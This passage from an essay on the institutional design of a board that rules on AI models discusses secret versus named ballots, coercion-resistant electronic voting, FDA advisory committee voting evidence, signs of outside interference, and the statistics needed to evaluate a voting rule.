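Pooling the counts shows outsiders roughly how often the board disagrees, but not in which cases. If the board published five separate counts of ten to one, the chance that the critic had cast all five no votes would be 22%. If it published only the total of 50 to 5, the chance would be 3%. However, a total of 55 to nil would reveal every vote, so the pool should be large enough to make a unanimous total unlikely.

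The best combination is to announce the outcome and the reasons immediately and publish one vote total for the whole year. The two-stage design described earlier publishes the experts' count on the day of the ruling. Delaying that count would make the design safer, and the company would still get the reasons immediately.

### Casting and counting the ballots

The vote should start with a clear question. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) recommends avoiding leading questions and double negatives, settling what the question means before anyone votes, and not discussing it during the vote. Otherwise, members may interpret the question differently without realising it. For example, "Should the board suspend this model?" is clearer than "Does the board see no reason not to maintain approval?"

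All members should then vote at the same time. Rhim and Goyal proved that members with a shared goal gain nothing from seeing earlier votes, and real members who see those votes may copy them.

In a secret ballot, secrecy has to be compulsory. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA s’ Advisory Committees*, a draft paper by Urfalino and Costa (2010), repeats the economist Thomas Schelling's point that if voters may choose whether to reveal their votes, anyone who threatens or bribes them can insist that they do. A member can refuse more easily if showing the vote would break the rules. The model clauses therefore forbid members to offer proof of their votes and governments to ask for it.

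To support a ban on photographs, members should leave their phones outside and vote alone in a booth. They should also be able to exchange a spoiled paper for a new one without giving a reason. A photograph of a marked paper then proves little, since the member could have exchanged the paper afterwards. For a yes-or-no question, dropping identical tokens into a box may be even better, because members don't write on them. With paper, a briber can tell a member to put a small dot in the corner and then ask whoever counts the papers to look for it.

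The chair and the director should not count the votes, because both may have to work with the countries that care about the result. Two people from the independent review body can count them in a few minutes while the members watch. They check that there are eleven ballots, announce only what the rule allows, and destroy the ballots once the time for challenges has passed.

In a sealed vote, each expert puts their signed ballot in an envelope that only the reviewers open. Experts should not receive copies, because a copy would let them prove to a briber how they voted.

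### What electronic voting can promise

Paper ballots work only if the members are in the same building. During an emergency they may have to vote from eleven countries within an hour, so the board also needs an electronic system.

Cryptographers have designed systems that let each voter check that the published list of encrypted votes includes their own, and let anyone check that the total matches the list. This protects the count from a dishonest official or a hacked server. But voters may be able to show a briber the same evidence as proof of how they voted.

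A voting system is receipt-free if voters cannot prove to anyone else how they voted, even if they want to. Josh Benaloh and Dwight Tuinstra introduced the idea in 1994. Coercion resistance is a stronger property that also protects voters who are ordered to abstain, vote at random or hand over their login. Ari Juels, Dario Catalano and Markus Jakobsson defined it in 2005. In their design, a voter can give the coercer a false login that appears to work. The system later discards any vote cast with that login, without revealing which vote it discarded.

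Neither property helps if an official stands behind the member throughout the vote, or if spyware on the member's laptop records the screen. Coercion resistance requires at least one private moment in which the member can cast the real vote. A government that employs its delegate can easily prevent this, so remote voting suits independent experts better than delegates. Encryption also cannot hide what the result itself reveals about how members voted.

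Encryption also creates a risk of losing the votes. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research held its annual election on a verifiable voting system called Helios. Three trustees each held part of the key, and decrypting the result required all three parts. One trustee lost his part, so the association had to hold the election again, this time requiring any two of the three parts. An AI board that encrypts its experts' votes for five years should adopt the two-of-three rule, because reviewers may leave or lose their keys long before the release date.

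### How the FDA's committees vote

The FDA's committees are a useful working example because they combine simultaneous voting with full disclosure of names. According to Urfalino and Costa, a standard committee has eleven members, like the example board, though absences and invited specialists change how many vote.

Until summer 2007, members voted aloud in turn and explained their votes as they went. Since then they have voted simultaneously, first by show of hands and from 2009 by machine. The guidance says officials should read out the names and votes shortly afterwards. It also says secret ballots are generally unsuitable because the public should know which expert holds which opinion. Urfalino and Costa found no sign that anyone had seriously considered a secret ballot, even among critics who worried that drug companies were influencing members.

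The FDA still lists the guidance as final, although it is not binding. A transcript from the FDA's paediatric committee shows how a vote worked in November 2025. Members voted on four medical devices, an official read the totals from a screen, and each member then stated their name and vote. The chair invited them to correct any errors. The totals showed three recusals (members standing aside because of a conflict of interest), but the members' own statements account for only two. The meeting moved on without anyone mentioning the difference, which readers can find only because the members stated their votes by name.

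These committees only advise the FDA, which can overrule them. The agency held just seven meetings in 2025 and went against its advisers after three of them, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. There was talk of phasing out meetings on individual drugs. But in July 2026 a committee voted nine to three that a company had not shown its treatment worked for heart disease in patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy (Rao 2026, *The FDA AdComm Reboot*). An AI board with binding rulings would face more pressure than these committees do.

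The change in 2007 seems to have improved the debate. Chan and Markou, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, studied 563 meetings between 1999 and 2016. After the change, the share of votes that were unanimous fell from 45% to 26%. The fall is about 12 percentage points after allowing for differences between the cases and the committees. Members also covered a wider range of subjects, shared the speaking time more equally and put more of their questions to one another. Chan and Markou attribute just over half of the fall in unanimity to this broader discussion. They argue that members who can't wait to see how others vote have to find out beforehand what the others know.

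Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, estimated that when panel members voted one after another, they went against their own assessment to follow earlier voters in about 9% of votes. Temporary members were more likely to do this than regular ones, so a board that brings in substitutes should be especially careful to have everyone vote at the same time.

It is less certain whether the decisions improved. Among drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, 6 of the 70 reviewed under the old system later left the market for reasons of safety or effectiveness, compared with 5 of 145 under the new one. That difference could be due to chance. New "boxed" warnings, the FDA's most serious kind, fell from 14 of 43 drugs to 6 of 68, which is less likely to be due to chance. But the later drugs had been on the market for less time, so problems had less time to appear.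 The FDA also tightened its rules on conflicts of interest at about the same time. Every committee switched at once, so there was no group still using the old system for comparison.

The FDA published members' names both before and after the change, so these results support simultaneous voting but are not evidence about secrecy. Simultaneous voting also does not remove every effect of speaking order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* found that members of one medical-device panel who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. An AI board could draw lots for the speaking order and have members write down a private estimate before the discussion.

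### Signs that the rule is failing

Each of the following signs can have an innocent explanation, so it should prompt questions from the review body before anyone draws a conclusion.

| Sign | What reviewers would look for | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Press reports that name voters correctly | A good guess from public statements |
| Read-out statements | The same phrases from several members, or from a company's submission | Members quoting the same test report |
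| Unanimity after a heated debate | Private estimates that still differed widely just before the vote | Members accepting a small risk for the same good reason |
| Votes that track nationality or investment | A pattern across many cases | Members knowing their home companies better |
| Decisions settled beforehand | Short debates in which nobody asks a question or changes position | An easy case |

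With sealed votes, reviewers can check whether a leak is accurate. A newspaper guessing blindly at the four dissenters in a seven-to-four vote would be right only once in 330 times, because there are that many ways to choose four members from eleven. An informed guess would do better, but several accurate reports in a row almost certainly mean that somebody is leaking the votes. After a true secret ballot, nobody can tell an accurate leak from an invented one. That gives members some protection, though an invented leak can still get an innocent member into trouble.

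Unanimity alone is weak evidence of a problem. A quarter of the FDA's votes were unanimous even under simultaneous voting, and many cases are easy. Unanimity becomes suspicious when members' private estimates differ but they all vote the same way. Suppose five members write that a model has a 30% chance of causing a serious incident, six write 2%, and an hour later all eleven vote to approve it. Reviewers should ask the five what changed their minds.

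An FDA case shows how committee members' votes can correlate with their financial ties. In February 2005 a committee of 32 narrowly supported keeping the painkiller Bextra on sale and letting a similar drug, Vioxx, return. As Urfalino and Costa recount, The New York Times then commissioned a study, which found that ten of the members had financial ties to drug companies. Those ten had voted nine to one in favour of each drug. Without them, the committee would have voted 12 to 8 against Bextra and 14 to 8 against Vioxx.

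The pattern across many FDA votes is much less clear. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec found a weak link between financial ties and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, members with ties were less likely to vote for approval. Reviewers on an AI board should therefore define a conflict before they look at any votes. Otherwise, they could choose the definition that produces the answer they expect.

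The question came up again in July 2026, when FDA staff raised concerns about conflicts of interest before a panel met to consider peptides popular with wellness influencers (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*). The panel backed two of them by eight votes to six, with one abstention (RAPS, *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides*). One or two members with a conflict could have decided a vote that close.

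### How many votes a test needs

Warning signs can reveal a bad failure, but a board will also want to know whether its rule changes behaviour in general. Suppose members dissent from the majority in 10% of votes when names are public, and the board expects sealed votes to raise this to 20%. The number of individual votes it needs under each rule is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

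Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of dissent. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With rates of 10% and 20%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01 = 196 votes.

With eleven votes per decision, that would take 18 decisions if every vote were independent. But dissents cluster on controversial models, so eleven votes on the same model contain less information than eleven votes on different models. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the number of votes needed by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of votes per decision and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.3, the multiplier is 1 + 10 × 0.3 = 4, so the board needs 784 votes, or about 71 decisions, under each rule.

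The answer depends heavily on the correlation and on the size of the change:

| Correlation between votes on the same decision | Decisions per rule, if dissent rises from 10% to 20% | Decisions per rule, if it rises from 10% to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 62 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 124 |
| 0.3 | 71 | 248 |
| 0.5 | 107 | 372 |

A board that ruled on forty models a year would need about three and a half years to collect 71 decisions under each rule, and more than twelve years to detect the smaller change. Comparing the numbers of serious incidents would take 45 years, because such incidents are rare, whereas every decision provides information about dissent.

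Dissent is only a stand-in for what the board cares about. A rise in dissent might mean that members feel free to say what they think, or that the debate has stopped persuading anyone. Reviewers can partly distinguish the two by checking whether members' votes match their private estimates. This check does not require names, so it also works with a true secret ballot if reviewers see the exact counts.

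### Learning sooner

The board can detect some problems from a single case, without statistics. For example, a member might report that an ambassador demanded a photograph of their ballot. To find such cases, the review body runs confidential audits, in which it picks decisions at random and asks each member in private whether anyone contacted them about the vote or seemed to know how they had voted.

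Suppose outsiders interfere in one decision in ten, and auditing a decision always reveals any interference. Twenty audits would then have an 88% chance of finding at least one case (1 − 0.9²⁰). If frightened members admit interference only half the time, the chance falls to 64%. A clean result is reassuring but far from conclusive. Even if members always answer honestly, twenty clean audits would be consistent with interference in up to about 14% of decisions.

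Introducing a new rule in stages would make the comparison fairer. The FDA had 16 to 18 committees on drugs alone. If half of them had kept the old system for another two years, researchers could have compared the two groups over the same period. A board with only eleven members could draw lots before each case to decide whether to publish the exact count that day or hold it for the yearly total. If members could choose secrecy case by case, they would probably choose it when they felt threatened. The secret votes would then come from the hardest cases, and secrecy might look harmful when it was helping. Researchers should therefore exclude cases in which the board switches to a secret ballot because of a threat.

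Drawing lots works less well for publishing names. A member who builds a reputation in the public votes may try to live up to it in the sealed ones, so the two kinds of vote would influence each other. The board would do better to use one rule for a few years and then the other, and accept that the cases may also change in the meantime.

The founding treaty should fix a review date and state what the reviewers will measure. Four years would suit a board that decides forty cases a year and uses each rule for half of them, since it would then have about 80 decisions under each rule. The reviewers should run the main statistical test only once, at the end. If they tested the results at five evenly spaced points and stopped at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm would rise from 5% to about 14%. They should still act on leaks and threats immediately.

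The treaty also has to specify which rule applies if the governments cannot agree at the review. If the existing rule continues, governments that benefit from it can block any change, as happened when the European Commission tried to publish votes in its committees. It would be better for the review body to recommend a rule that takes effect unless eight of the eleven governments vote by name to reject it.
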